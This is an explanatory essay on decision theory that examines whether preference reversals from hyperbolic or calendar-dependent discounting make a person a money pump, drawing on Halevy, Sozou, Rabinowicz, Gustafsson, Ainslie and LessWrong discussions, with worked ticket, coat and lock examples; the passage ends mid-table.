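Participants in a 2010 discussion on the forum LessWrong mixed up discount rates that vary with delay and rates that vary with the date. A commenter called RHollerith defended constant discount rates, arguing that "if your discount rate is not constant, you are a money pump". Another commenter, RobinZ, was thinking of a rate that was a fixed function of the calendar date, and thought such a rate was safe. RHollerith took this to mean that RobinZ didn't understand preference reversals.

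RobinZ then worked out an example in which the discount rate is zero in 2000 and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, reaching 1% in 2010 and 2% in 2020. In 2000, $100 due in 2010 is worth $95.14, and $100 due in 2020 is worth $81.98. In 2010, the payment due in 2020 is worth $86.17. As RobinZ pointed out, a ten-year wait therefore reduces a payment's value more in 2010 than in 2000. But this does not change the ranking of any two payments. In 2000, the 2020 payment is worth 81.98/95.14 = 86.17% as much as the 2010 payment, and the ratio is the same in 2010.

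Nick Tarleton traced the confusion to two dates that might affect a person's valuation: the date when a benefit arrives and the date when she values it. He noted that it is always harmless if only the arrival date matters, but she might be inconsistent if the valuation date matters. If only the gap between the two dates matters, which is what people usually mean by discounting, she is consistent only if she discounts exponentially.

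RHollerith's warning holds for discount rates that vary with how far off an outcome is, but not for rates that vary with the calendar date. Even a person whose preferences reverse becomes a money pump only if a trader can find trades that turn the reversal into a loss.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from questions that people answer in a single sitting. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, people typically valued $15 now as highly as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. The amount they wanted quadrupled over the first year but less than doubled over the next two. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes how researchers, finding that hyperbolic curves closely fit such choices, proposed hyperbolic discounting to explain impulsive behaviour that defeats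 people's long-term plans. But that explanation works only if people's rankings change over time, and answers from a single day cannot show whether they do.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, sets out what the inference requires. Using the payments from the ticket example, his argument compares three choices:

| Choice | When she makes it | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance choice | Year 0 | $60 in year 4 | $100 in year 5 |
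| Immediate choice | Year 0 | $60 in year 0 | $100 in year 1 |
| Final choice | Year 4 | $60 in year 4 | $100 in year 5 |

Stationarity means that her advance choice matches her immediate choice, because at any one time, delaying both payments equally does not change how she ranks them. Time invariance means that her immediate choice matches her final choice, because her ranking of the same amounts at the same delays does not depend on the year. Time consistency means that her advance choice matches her final choice. Each property requires a different pair of the three choices to match, so any two properties imply the third. Halevy proves this for all amounts and dates.

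The hyperbolic discounter chooses $100 in advance but $60 immediately and in year 4, so she is time-invariant but neither stationary nor time-consistent. The woman who keeps the same weight on each calendar year also chooses $100 in advance and $60 immediately, but she chooses $100 in year 4, so she is time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. The person whose factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 chooses $60 both times in year 0 and $100 in year 4, so she is stationary but neither time-invariant nor time-consistent. A researcher who predicts a reversal only because the advance and immediate choices differ is therefore assuming time invariance.

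This assumption is stronger than it sounds. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but does not want one every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that she will have some in nine days. She may want wine today but not in ten days, which violates stationarity. When the tenth day comes, she still does not want wine, so she has not changed her mind. She violates time invariance only because the definition ignores what she drank the day before.

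Schwarz concludes that Halevy's framework implicitly assumes separability, meaning the value of a benefit on one day does not depend on what the person gets on other days. Halevy says he imposes no such restriction. Schwarz's objection seems right for goods like wine, where a preference between a glass on one day and a glass on another means little until we know what else she will drink. The objection matters less for the two tickets, as long as the rest of her income and spending stays the same.

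Halevy also measured all three choices in an experiment with first-year economics students. In the first week, the students stated how much they would need a week later to give up $100 immediately, and how much they would need in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. In week 4, they chose again between $100 immediately and a larger amount a week later. A random draw determined which choices Halevy's team would pay out.

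Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 (48%) were time-consistent. Of those 56, 15 were not stationary, so anyone judging from their first-week answers would have wrongly expected a reversal. Another 25 were stationary but changed their minds by week 4, which no one could have inferred from their first-week answers. Only 12 students were time-invariant but not stationary, as the standard hyperbolic account requires, and only 3 of those 12 leaned towards immediate payment. In a second version with 59 students, 6 were time-invariant but not stationary, and 5 of those 6 leaned towards immediate payment.

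These figures treat even a $1 difference between answers as a change of preference. If we ignore differences that small, almost 60% of the students in the main experiment were time-consistent. Some changes of preference also did not come from a discount function. Some students took the immediate payment no matter how much the later one offered, and most of them gave different answers in the two weeks. Halevy suggests that they may have been short of cash in one of those weeks.

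Another test, *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), followed people's choices over time. Respondents chose between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one several weeks before the sooner payment, and again immediately before it. If they discounted hyperbolically, more of them should have switched to the sooner sum than to the later one, but switches in both directions were equally common. Both studies used money over fairly short delays, and some researchers argue that money is a poor test because people need not spend a payment on the day they receive it. The results are still evidence against inferring a preference reversal from a hyperbolic discount curve.

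### A hyperbolic curve from an unknown risk

A person may also have hyperbolic weights because she does not know how risky a promise is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, models someone who discounts a future reward only because she may never receive it. Suppose one firm issued both S and L, and neither ticket will pay if the firm goes bankrupt. The hazard rate, λ, measures how likely the firm is to fail in each short stretch of time, given that it has survived so far. If λ is constant and known, the probability that the firm survives for t years is e^(−λt), so the holder discounts exponentially, by a factor of e^(−λ) a year.

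If she does not know λ, she has to average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the firm is perfectly safe and that it has a 50% chance of failing each year. For her, the firm then has a 75% chance of surviving one year and a 62.5% chance of surviving two. The first year of delay therefore reduces a payment's value by a quarter, but the second reduces what remains by only a sixth, because a firm that survives the first year is more likely to be a safe one.

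Sozou considers a whole range of possible hazard rates, with low rates more likely than high ones. If their probabilities follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, then the probability density of each rate λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains how averaging over these rates gives exactly the hyperbolic function:

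∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

A person with no pure time preference can give the same answers in year 0 as an impatient hyperbolic discounter. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions rule out a dislike of waiting.

The two people part ways as time passes. If the firm is still in business in year s, its holder has evidence that it is fairly safe. The probability that it will survive until year t, given that it has survived until year s, is

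[1/(1 + kt)] / [1/(1 + ks)] = (1 + ks)/(1 + kt).

With k = 1, she gives year 5 a weight of 5/6 when she reaches year 4. L is then worth $83.33 to her and S is worth $60, the same values as for the woman who attached her weights to calendar years, so she keeps L. Her discount function in year 4 is still hyperbolic, but it is now 1/(1 + 0.2 × delay), which is much flatter, because her average estimate of the hazard rate has fallen from 1 to 0.2.

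Her ranking stays the same because each year of survival raises the chance of every later payment by the same proportion, as it did for the person who does not know when she will die. The firm's survival to year 4 multiplies the value of both tickets by five, from $12 to $60 for S and from $16.67 to $83.33 for L.

If she went back to 1/(1 + delay) in year 4, she would value L at $50 and switch to S. But she would be making a mistake about probability, because she would be ignoring four years of evidence about the firm. Sozou's model can explain why people give hyperbolic answers on a single day, but not why someone who learns from experience would reverse their preference. Halevy offers this kind of risk as one explanation for the students who were time-consistent but not stationary. A student might distrust the experimenter at first, but be willing to wait another week once the money has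 arrived as promised.

A change of firm can make her seem to have reversed her preference when she hasn't. Suppose that in year 4 a firm she knows nothing about offers her a choice between $60 now and $100 in a year. With k = 1, she takes the $60, because the firm has no record and she gives its promise a weight of only 1/2. That same day, she would still refuse to exchange L for S. Her two choices concern promises from different firms, one of which she has good reason to trust more, but an observer who recorded only the amounts and delays would conclude that she had abandoned the preference she had in year 0.

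## How can a trader profit from a reversal, and does foresight prevent it?

A trader can profit from a reversal by selling someone what she prefers now, waiting until her preference reverses, and then selling her back what she gave up. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter who weights each payment by 1/(1 + delay) starts with ticket S, which pays $60 in year 4. In year 0, a trader offers her ticket L, which pays $100 in year 5, in exchange for S and $1. S is worth $12 to her and L $16.67, so she accepts. In year 4, just before S pays, he offers her S in exchange for L and another $1. S is now worth $60 to her and L only $50, so she accepts again and ends up with her original ticket and $2 less.

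This is a delayed pump. If the ticket holder had kept S, she would have received $60 in year 4. If she trades, she still gets $60 in year 4, but she has $1 less in year 0 and another $1 less in year 4. Trading doesn't leave her with more money on any date, so it is dominated however much or little she cares about each year. The woman who borrowed $100 for ten years, by contrast, had the money early.

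Her preferences are never cyclic, because there are only two tickets and at every moment she ranks one above the other. The professor's three preferences conflict on a single afternoon, but hers conflict only if we compare her ranking in year 0 with her ranking in year 4. To pump her, the trader also has to wait until after year 3.5, when she has changed her mind. If he came back a minute after the first trade, she would refuse to return L.

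He could charge much more than $2, since she would pay up to $4.67 for the first swap and up to $10 for the second. *The Arithmetic of Discounting* points out that a bank that discounted hyperbolically could be exploited in the same way, because a financier could trade its long-term debt against its short-term debt. If the bank valued the two tickets as she does and traded at those values, he could give it L for S in year 0, reverse the exchange in year 4, and keep the full $14.67.

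The trader can use each pair of tickets only once, because nothing is left to swap after S pays. The dean, by contrast, can start again as soon as the professor has his old contract back. An exponential discounter would not complete one round, because her ranking of the two tickets never changes.

### A winter coat sold every spring

The psychiatrist Ainslie (1991) describes a seasonal version of this trade. A man's neighbours buy his skimobile every spring for $500 and sell it back to him every autumn for $1,000, and they soon become richer than he is. In *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses* (2010), Ainslie describes the general strategy, in which a competitor buys something from an inconsistent person when she values it too little and sells it back to her when she values it more.

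The recipe also works on people who are consistent but very impatient. Suppose a winter coat is worth $100 to its owner when winter begins. She sells it to a neighbour for $40 in spring and buys it back for $90 in autumn. One possible owner discounts exponentially by a factor of 1/3 per half-year, so she gives a benefit a year away a weight of 1/9. Another discounts hyperbolically with weights of 1/(1 + 4 × delay), with delay in years, so her weight is also 1/3 at half a year but 1/5 at a year.

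In spring, each of them values next winter's coat at $33.33, so she prefers the $40. Each would also approve of the whole deal if the neighbour explained it, because the $90 she will pay in autumn is worth only $30 to her in spring. In autumn, each is glad to pay $90 for a coat worth $100.

The coat trade on its own is therefore a loan, with the coat as security. The owner has her coat every winter, gets $40 each spring and repays $90 six months later. She pays a terrible rate, 125% for half a year, but she gets the money early. In the forum discussion *does hyperbolic discounting really exist*, one participant made the same point about payday loans and credit-card debt, which show that people discount steeply but not that they reverse their preferences.

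The two owners disagree only when they consider the deal earlier:

| When she judges the deal | Exponential owner | Hyperbolic owner |
|---|---|---|
| The previous autumn | 40/3 − 90/9 = +$3.33 | 40/3 − 90/5 = −$4.67 |
| Spring | 40 − 90/3 = +$10 | 40 − 90/3 = +$10 |

In autumn, the hyperbolic owner hopes not to sell her coat next spring, but six months later she wants to sell it. A trader can profit from this reversal by charging her $1 in autumn for a contract that forbids the sale and another $1 in spring to tear it up. She then sells the coat just as she would have done without him, but she is $2 poorer. The exponential owner would never buy the contract, because she looks forward to the sale in autumn and still wants it in spring. The evidence of a money pump is therefore the hyperbolic owner's willingness to pay to stop the sale and then to restore it, not the neighbour's profit on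 the coat.

### Seeing the second trade coming

One objection is that a person who saw the second trade coming would refuse the first. The philosopher Frederic Schick raised it in 1986 against the money pump for cyclic preferences, saying that someone who sees what is in store for him can reject the offer, since he "need not act as if he wore blinders" (quoted in Rabinowicz).

For the ticket holder, it is not enough to know the trader's plans. She also has to know what she herself will want in year 4. A naive person does not foresee her own preference reversals. She may hear in year 0 that the trader will offer S back to her in year 4, and not worry about it, because she expects to turn him down. A sophisticated person foresees the reversal and plans around it. She can do this by backward induction, which means working out what she would choose at the last decision, then treating that choice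 as settled when she considers the decision before it:

1. If she holds L in year 4, she will pay $1 for S, because $59 is worth more to her then than L's $50.
2. So if she accepts L in year 0, she will pay $1 now and $1 in year 4 and end up with S. In year 0, that is worth −1 + 59/5 = $10.80.
3. If she refuses, she keeps S, which is worth $12. She refuses.

The trader gains nothing by asking again in years 1, 2 and 3. The agent knows she will end up with S whatever happens, so any fee she pays along the way is wasted.

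Only the naive woman loses her $2, and it is doubtful whether her loss counts against her preferences, because the trader knows what she will want in year 4 and she doesn't. Her mistake is a bad forecast, like that of the payday borrower who always expects to be more patient next month. If she has swapped back every time for ten years, she should have learned to expect it. But that is a criticism of her failure to learn, and it would not apply to a sophisticated woman with the same discount function.

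### A persistent trader

Foresight can protect the professor too. He prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and A⁻ is A minus a small fee. Suppose the dean offers him the usual swaps, from A to C to B to A⁻, and stops as soon as he refuses one. The professor foresees that if he trades C for B, he will then pay to get A back and finish with A⁻, which he likes less than C. He therefore makes the first swap and refuses the second. He keeps C, which he prefers to the contract he started with.

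In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a persistent trader can get round this defence. Suppose the dean will visit three times, and whenever the professor refuses an offer, the dean will repeat it on the next visit. On the last visit the professor will trade, because he will prefer the dean's offer to what he has and no further offer will follow. On the second visit he knows that he will trade on the third. If he refuses on the second, he will only finish one step further back in the cycle, and he prefers each step to the one before it. So he will trade on the second visit as well.

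On the first visit, he expects to make two more trades later whether he accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he will go from A to C to B to A⁻, and if he refuses, he will go only from A to C to B. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he accepts, even though he knows he will end up paying for the contract he already holds. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of visits and for cycles of any length, as long as the fees stay too small to change the professor's preferences.

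The argument holds whether the dean visits three times in an afternoon or once each spring, as long as the contracts are for a job that begins after the last visit and the professor's preferences don't change. The persistent dean succeeds because the professor can't keep A just by saying no once, while the trader with the tickets fails because the woman can keep S that way.

Backward induction has its own critics. Suppose the professor turns down the dean's first offer. By his own reasoning that was a mistake, so it is unclear why he should still trust himself to choose rationally on the next two visits. Without that trust, he can't predict what would follow a refusal, and the argument for accepting the first offer fails. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, presses this objection and accuses Rabinowicz of wrongly denying that it applies. The remark Dougherty quotes is about the ordinary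 pump, which ends at the first refusal, and is correct about that pump. But the objection does apply to the persistent trader. Rabinowicz's fallback is that in a short series the professor could dismiss one or two mistakes as flukes. Dougherty replies that this doesn't help someone who has little faith in himself to begin with.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by putting the payment first. In their version, the dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the professor accepts one. He first asks the professor to pay a small bribe and keep A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers him B for A, and if he refuses again, C for A.

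If the professor reached the last offer, he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the first offer he is in effect choosing between A⁻ and B. He prefers A⁻, so he pays to keep what he already has.

Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument needs no assumption about what the professor would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show this by supposing that it is rational for him to refuse to pay. He would then reach the second offer without having acted irrationally, so he would still have reason to trust himself. If he refused B, he would go on to take C, which he likes less than B, so he would take B. But he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing to pay was not rational after all.

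They also describe a ruinous version in which the professor's preference between any two of the contracts would hold despite a one-cent difference in price. The dean first offers to let him keep A for $1,000,000.02. Each time he refuses, the dean offers him the next contract in the cycle for one cent less. At one offer a second, the full series would last more than three years. If the professor has the money, he accepts the first offer, which ends the series immediately.

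### Foresight fails when she holds both tickets

Dougherty's own pump does not rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A seller will offer her strawberry for vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. She prefers the result of each swap, whatever she does about the other two, so she makes all three and ends up with a pint of each flavour and less money. Refusing the first swap would not have kept her where she was, because she would still have made the other two.

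The same device works on a preference reversal. Suppose the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter holds one S and one L, and knows that the trader will make her exactly two offers. In year 0 he will offer her a second L for her S and $1. In year 4 he will offer her an S for one L and $1. She will accept the year 4 offer whatever she did in year 0, because S will then be worth $10 more to her than L. In year 0, replacing an S with an L is worth $3.67 to her after the fee, whatever she does in year 4. So she accepts both offers and ends up with one S and one L, as she began, but $2 poorer.

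She can foresee all of this and still have no reason to refuse the first offer. If she refused it, she would trade away her only L in year 4 and be left with two S tickets. In year 0, she values two S tickets minus the later fee at $23.80, and one of each ticket minus both fees at $27.47. She pays the first dollar because that is the only way to still have an L after the later trade.

Dougherty admits that his method works only if the goods come in separate units and a person's preference between two units doesn't depend on what else she has. Tickets that pay money meet these conditions fairly well, at least for small sums, but the professor's contracts do not, because he can hold only one job. The method also assumes that one choice does not influence another. If refusing in year 0 would make the ticket holder refuse in year 4 too, she should refuse, because keeping both tickets and paying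 nothing is worth $28.67 to her. Dougherty suggests securing this independence by assuming that she always chooses according to her preferences and that her choices don't change them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that a choice could still affect how rationally she makes the next one.

Rabinowicz describes a similar trap for someone who expects her beliefs to get worse. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that by next month she will be only 50% confident of some claim, and that if this happens the claim will be 75% likely. Today a bookie sells her two bets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if her confidence drops to 50%. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, but the bookie refunds the $15 if her confidence doesn't drop. If it does drop, he buys the second bet back next month for $10, so she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second, a net loss of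 $1. If it doesn't drop, she gets her $15 back but loses the $1 she paid for the first bet.

Suppose the bookie will approach her next month whether or not she accepts today's two bets. If her confidence has dropped by then, he will offer her $10 for a promise to pay him $20 if the claim is true. She knows she will agree, although by today's estimate the promise will cost her $15 on average. Like the woman with two tickets, she can foresee the later exchange but can't prevent it by declining the earlier one. If the bookie gives her a small discount on each of today's bets, she does better to accept them.

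### Paying for a lock

A trader can also profit from a person's foresight. Suppose a sophisticated woman holds only ticket L, and she knows that in year 4 someone will offer her S for it as an even swap and that she will accept. So in year 0, L is worth only as much to her as S, which is $12. A trader then offers her a lock, a contract that prevents her from exchanging the ticket. With the lock, L is worth its full $16.67 to her, so she would pay up to $4.67 for the lock, and she buys it for $3.

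She ends up with $100 in year 5 after spending $3 in year 0. She could have had the same $100 for free by turning down both the lock and the swap. So she chose a dominated course, even though she knew every offer and her own future preferences. She is like the professor who bribes the dean to leave him with A. In both cases, accepting any offer settles the outcome, so the argument doesn't rely on the agent trusting herself after a mistake.

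A naive woman would turn down the lock as a waste of money, since she fully expects to keep L. In year 4 she would swap it for S and receive $60 then, when she could have had $100 a year later. She gives up $40 where the sophisticated woman spent $3, but what she gets is not dominated, because she gets it sooner. The effect of foresight on the same discount function therefore depends on what the woman holds and what the trader offers:

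| She starts with | What the trader offers | Naive result | Sophisticated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | L for S and $1 in year 0; S for L and $1 in year 4 | S, $2 poorer | S |
| S and L | The same two swaps | S and L, $2 poorer | S and L, $2 poorer |
| L | A lock for $3 in year 0; S for L in year 4 | S | L, $3 poorer |

The woman who buys the lock may simply be prudent, since by her own estimate in year 0 she is $1.67 better off than if she had not bought it. People make similar purchases when no trader is trying to exploit them. The economist Laibson gives the example of American retirement plans, which charge savers a penalty for withdrawing money early, and suggests that a house can serve the same purpose because it is slow and costly to sell. Ainslie reports that even pigeons and rats can learn to use a device whose only effect is to prevent them from changing their preference later.

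On the other hand, the lock protects her only from her own later choice. A householder who insures against fire can't prevent every fire by choice, but the ticket holder could keep L by refusing one offer in year 4. She pays $3 for the lock because she knows she won't refuse. In year 4, the lock looks to her like a bad purchase, because it cost $3 and keeps her from a ticket that she then values $10 more than her own.

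The professor could defend his bribe in much the same way, as protection against his own later choices. But his preferences are the same at the first offer as at the last, so he has no change of mind to guard against. He already prefers A to B, and he would give up A for B only because he expects that he would otherwise give up A for C. The ticket holder does expect her preference to change, and she has to decide in year 0 whether her current preference or her year 4 preference should determine what happens to her ticket. If she is entitled to act on her current preference, $3 may be a reasonable price for getting her way.

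Who sells the lock also matters. If the temptation would arise without the seller, he provides a useful service and at worst charges too much for it. If he will also offer the woman the swap in year 4, he is charging her for protection from himself, much as the dean does. Her choices are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether anyone has exploited her.

A lock also has to be hard to open. In year 4 she would pay up to $10 to be free to swap, so a penalty for breaking the contract works only if it is more than $10. Suppose the seller plans to offer her a key for $9. If she foresees that she would buy the key, she will not buy the lock. If she knows that she will be tempted but underestimates how strongly, she may pay $3 for the lock and $9 for the key, and then swap L for S anyway. Partial foresight can therefore leave her $12 poorer than no foresight, because without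 any she would have skipped the lock and swapped for free.

### Resolve instead of a lock

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational person should not need to bind herself in advance. As Rabinowicz explains his view, a resolute agent considers all the outcomes she could reach, chooses a plan that leads to one worth having, and then carries it out. She does not work around her later choices as if they were someone else's.

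The resolute holder of L decides in year 0 to keep it, refuses the swap in year 4, and saves the $3. A resolute holder of S does even better against the original trader, because she pays him $1 for L and then refuses to swap back. If she held one ticket of each kind, she would do the same and finish with two L tickets.

Resolve may help the professor less than the ticket holder, who knows what to aim for because she prefers L in year 0. The professor also needs a contract worth aiming for, and on Davidson and colleagues' view he has none. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if no option in it is worth choosing from the whole set, and benign if at least one is. The professor could resolve to accept two of the dean's swaps and refuse the third if his cycle is benign, but he would not know what to resolve if it is vicious.

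Her difficulty comes in year 4, when she prefers S and has to turn it down. McClennen answers that adopting a plan changes how a resolute person later evaluates her options. Having decided to keep L, she will regard it as the better choice in year 4. But if resolve works this way, it protects her by preventing the reversal, and someone who still prefers S in year 4 gets no guidance from it.

Rabinowicz denies that McClennen has simply given the woman a free way to bind herself. He says a resolute agent "is not a robot", because she has to decide again in year 4 and can still swap then. If she could settle in year 0 what she will do in year 4, she would have an extra option in year 0 and face a different problem from the one we started with.

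Ainslie suggests that a person could keep such a resolution, even if her discount function stays hyperbolic, by adopting a personal rule, which means treating her present choice as a precedent for a series of similar ones. This might work for the hyperbolic owner of the winter coat. In spring, this year's sale is worth $10 to her, but next year's sale, judged from the same moment, is worth 40/5 − 90/7 = −$4.86, and the next two are worth −$3.74 and −$2.92. So each spring she would like to sell the coat one last time. If she believes that selling it now means selling it for the next three years as well, the four sales together are worth −$1.52, and she keeps her coat.

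In his 1991 paper, Ainslie describes a longer series of choices for a man who owns a skimobile and a sailing boat. At the end of each season, the man can sell the vehicle he has been using and get $250, or keep it and save $1,000 nine months later. If he considers one choice alone and weights the future saving by 1/(1 + delay in months), the saving is worth only $100 to him, so he sells. If he thinks of the choice as settling forty such choices over twenty years, he will keep his vehicles unless someone offers him more than about $354 for one. His neighbours were offering $500, however, so this way of thinking would not be enough to stop him selling. Ainslie thinks that people resist such offers by also following broader rules about never wasting money, and because they dislike seeing their neighbours grow rich at their expense.

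Personal rules are easy to break, because an exception is always attractive. Ainslie imagines someone at midnight who can have two more hours of fun but will be tired at work the next day. For that night alone, staying up is worth 64 units to him and going to bed is worth 49. Over ten nights, a rule of always going to bed is worth 105, while always staying up is worth 78. But staying up tonight and going to bed on time for the other nine would be worth 120. He goes to bed only if he believes that an exception tonight would lead to more. If the ticket holder will face her choice only once, she has even less to support her resolution, because she has no later choices to protect.

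Rabinowicz accepts that resolve is good to have, but he denies that rationality requires it. In his view, whether a decision is rational depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it. In year 0, she should take into account whether she can control her later choices. He proposes a compromise called wise choice, in which a person considers only plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them.

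Under wise choice, whether the holder of L should buy the lock depends on how likely she is to keep a resolution. An unlocked ticket is worth $16.67 to her if she holds out and $12 if she gives in, while a locked one is worth $13.67 after the $3 fee. So she should buy the lock if she thinks her chance of holding out is below about 36%. Rabinowicz observes that this kind of self-control tends to be stronger over short periods. A woman who could trust herself to refuse a swap for an afternoon might therefore have good reason to pay for a lock that has to last four years.

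## Why do some theorists require the trades to be rapid?

The trader in the ticket example waits four years between his two offers, and some people think a real money pump has to run faster. In a discussion of payday loans in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one participant wanted to exclude pumps that need "a minimum time to elapse", because in the truest kind the exchanges "would all be accepted at the same time or in rapid series". An earlier comment there had rejected expensive loans as examples, though with some discomfort, because they fitted the usual picture of a money pump only on doubtful assumptions about how much timing matters.

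Few theorists seem to require rapid trades explicitly. More often, they require that the person's preferences stay the same while she trades. Gustafsson holds them constant from the first offer to the last and requires that she know the offers in advance, but he doesn't specify how long the trades may take. Davidson and colleagues treated a preference as a disposition that lasts for a period, but didn't say how long. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, asks "in what circumstances and under what assumptions" cyclic preferences would turn a man called George into a money pump. The ordinary pump doesn't work on George because he can reason backwards from the last offer, but one designed by Rabinowicz ruins him. He would be safe if he could choose a whole course of action and stick to it, and Sobel thinks that lacking this ability is a misfortune and not a fault. These conditions concern George's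 foresight and self-control, which don't depend on how quickly he trades.

A writer who describes a quick series of swaps doesn't have to state separately that the agent's preferences stay constant, which may be why the two conditions are easy to confuse.

### What speed is supposed to secure

A time limit is attractive because a lot can change between two trades, including what the person wants. Suppose a man pays a small fee each time to swap tacos for pizza on Monday, back to tacos on Tuesday, and back to pizza on Wednesday. He wants something tasty, and by Tuesday he is tired of pizza. If he had made all three swaps within five minutes, boredom with pizza could not have explained them. A participant in the forum discussion used a similar change of appetite to explain why following fashion is not a money pump. Someone who replaces her wardrobe every year wants to wear whatever is in style,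 and each year she gets to.

But some tastes change quickly. Another participant described a fictional swindler whose schoolmates share their sandwiches with him for free, then buy them back when they get hungry a few hours later at most. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong mentions people who rank the same two options differently depending on how the choice is phrased, and a trader can rephrase an offer in seconds. The trades themselves may also change what a person wants. A contributor to *a confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that the money pump assumes they don't.

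Other tastes last for decades. Gustafsson's coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one, and may do so all her adult life. A café could give her a voucher for a one-lump coffee, redeemable next Christmas. It could exchange that for a three-lump voucher in March, exchange the three-lump voucher for a two-lump one in June, and charge her in September to get the one-lump voucher back. The fault in her preferences, if there is one, is the same as if the café had made all three exchanges in one morning.

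Some philosophers object that a person must be free to revise her preferences once the trades begin. Gustafsson, who attributes the objection to Anand, Hansson and Nozick, agrees that revising them doesn't seem irrational. But if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape the pump, he says, then the argument against those preferences has succeeded. This reply works however fast the trades are, although delay makes accidental escapes more common. Suppose the dean makes one offer each spring, and by the second spring the professor has quarrelled with his colleagues and stopped caring about rank. He escapes by luck, which isn't evidence of whether his old preferences were rational. Gustafsson needs only a possible case in which the professor keeps them.

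A delay can also change the goods. A coat is more useful in autumn than in spring, so a person who sells one in spring and buys one in autumn has not obviously returned to where she started. *a confusion about preference orderings* makes this point using the diagrams that people draw to explain money pumps, which have a letter for each state of affairs and an arrow between any two states to show which is better. The direction of each arrow depends only on the two letters it connects, so the agent in the diagram cannot care when she is in a state. To represent someone who does, we need a larger set of states, with one letter for having the coat in spring and another for having it in autumn. She might then prefer $40 to the spring coat and the autumn coat to $90 without having cyclic preferences.

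This brings back the problem of how finely to divide outcomes. Gustafsson's rule depends on whether rationality requires indifference between two outcomes. He contrasts it with the philosopher John Broome's rule, on which two outcomes are different exactly when rationality permits a preference between them. The rules give different answers if two outcomes are so unlike each other that a rational person would neither rank them nor be indifferent. Gustafsson rejects Broome's rule because it would absurdly count them as the same outcome. Neither rule settles whether the same coat on two dates counts as one outcome or two.

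We can often avoid that question by asking what the owner missed while she was without the coat. She missed nothing if she would have left it in the cupboard from April to October, and what she sold and bought back was the same thing both times, a coat for next winter. But if she gave it up for even an hour in a snowstorm, she missed an hour of warmth. The two tickets are an easier case because neither is any use to its holder until it pays out.

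People may also use goods between trades, or find that a bill has come due. One example in the forum discussion is a man who would buy a new games console, realise that he could no longer pay his rent, and sell the console at a large loss. A few months later he would do the same again. Other participants thought that he was very impatient or bad at budgeting, but he did get to play with each console for a while, and the money was worth more to him once the rent was due. Another participant had heard that people often cancel their life insurance after a few years and later buy a new policy, which is more expensive because they are older. They lose money by switching, but they were insured while they paid for it. These explanations would not be available if the man had sold an unopened console an hour after buying it, or if someone had cancelled and replaced her policy on the same day. However,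 the time between trades does not always show whether someone has used a good, since a person can eat a sandwich in five minutes and leave a voucher in a drawer for a year.

Fast trades also remove the need to discount the fees. The exponential owner of the winter coat received $40 in spring and paid $90 in autumn, and at her discount factor of 1/3 per half-year she was content to pay that much to have the money early. If she had instead sold the coat for $40 in the morning and bought it back for $90 six hours later, she would still have lost $50. At the same discount rate, having $40 six hours early is worth only about 6 cents to her, so impatience would explain almost none of that loss. However, discounting can excuse a loss only if the trader receives some money along the way, and the ticket holder who starts and ends with S receives none.

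New information can make a person reverse a trade too. A former bookseller in the forum discussion used to buy underpriced books and later sell them back to the same shop, in one case the next day for about fifteen times what he had paid. He said these shops had tens of thousands of books and no computerised inventory, and whoever had priced a book might have left or forgotten about it. Another participant replied that a change in what the shop knew would explain this better than intransitive preferences would. Similarly, a player of the online game *EverQuest* tried to trade a weapon for a better one, sometimes realised only afterwards that a deal had been bad, and eventually traded back for the original weapon with much less money left. Both the shop and the player had misjudged what things were worth. Trading quickly did not protect them, and it may have made things worse by leaving less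 time to check.

The last advantage of speed is that it lets a trader repeat the cycle more often. One participant suggested that, because people's preferences change, a trader may only be able to pump someone a few times before she notices the loop and corrects it. Speed would help him finish before she noticed, but he would then be relying on her not understanding what was happening, which Gustafsson's condition about advance knowledge rules out. The trader needs to repeat the cycle only if he wants to get rich, because one round is enough for the argument against her preferences.

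### The ticket pump in a week

Even a strict time limit would not exclude pumps that use a preference reversal. The hyperbolic discounter's preference between S and L switches at year 3.5, so the trader can make one offer just before then and the other just after. At year t, she values S at 60/(5 − t) and L at 100/(6 − t). At year 3.49, S is worth $39.74 to her and L $39.84, so she will pay 10 cents to exchange S for L. At year 3.51, about a week later, S is worth $40.27 and L $40.16, so she will pay another 10 cents to change back. She ends up with S and 20 cents less than if she had never traded.

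Neither ticket paid out during the week, both are still due to pay the same amounts on the same dates, and she learned nothing new about either. Only her ranking changed. As before, foresight would protect her if she held only S, but not if she held both tickets.

The gap between the offers does affect how much the trader can charge:

| When he makes the two offers | Gap | Most she would pay first | Most she would pay second |
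|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 and 4 | 4 years | $4.67 | $10.00 |
| Years 1.5 and 4 | 2.5 years | $5.08 | $10.00 |
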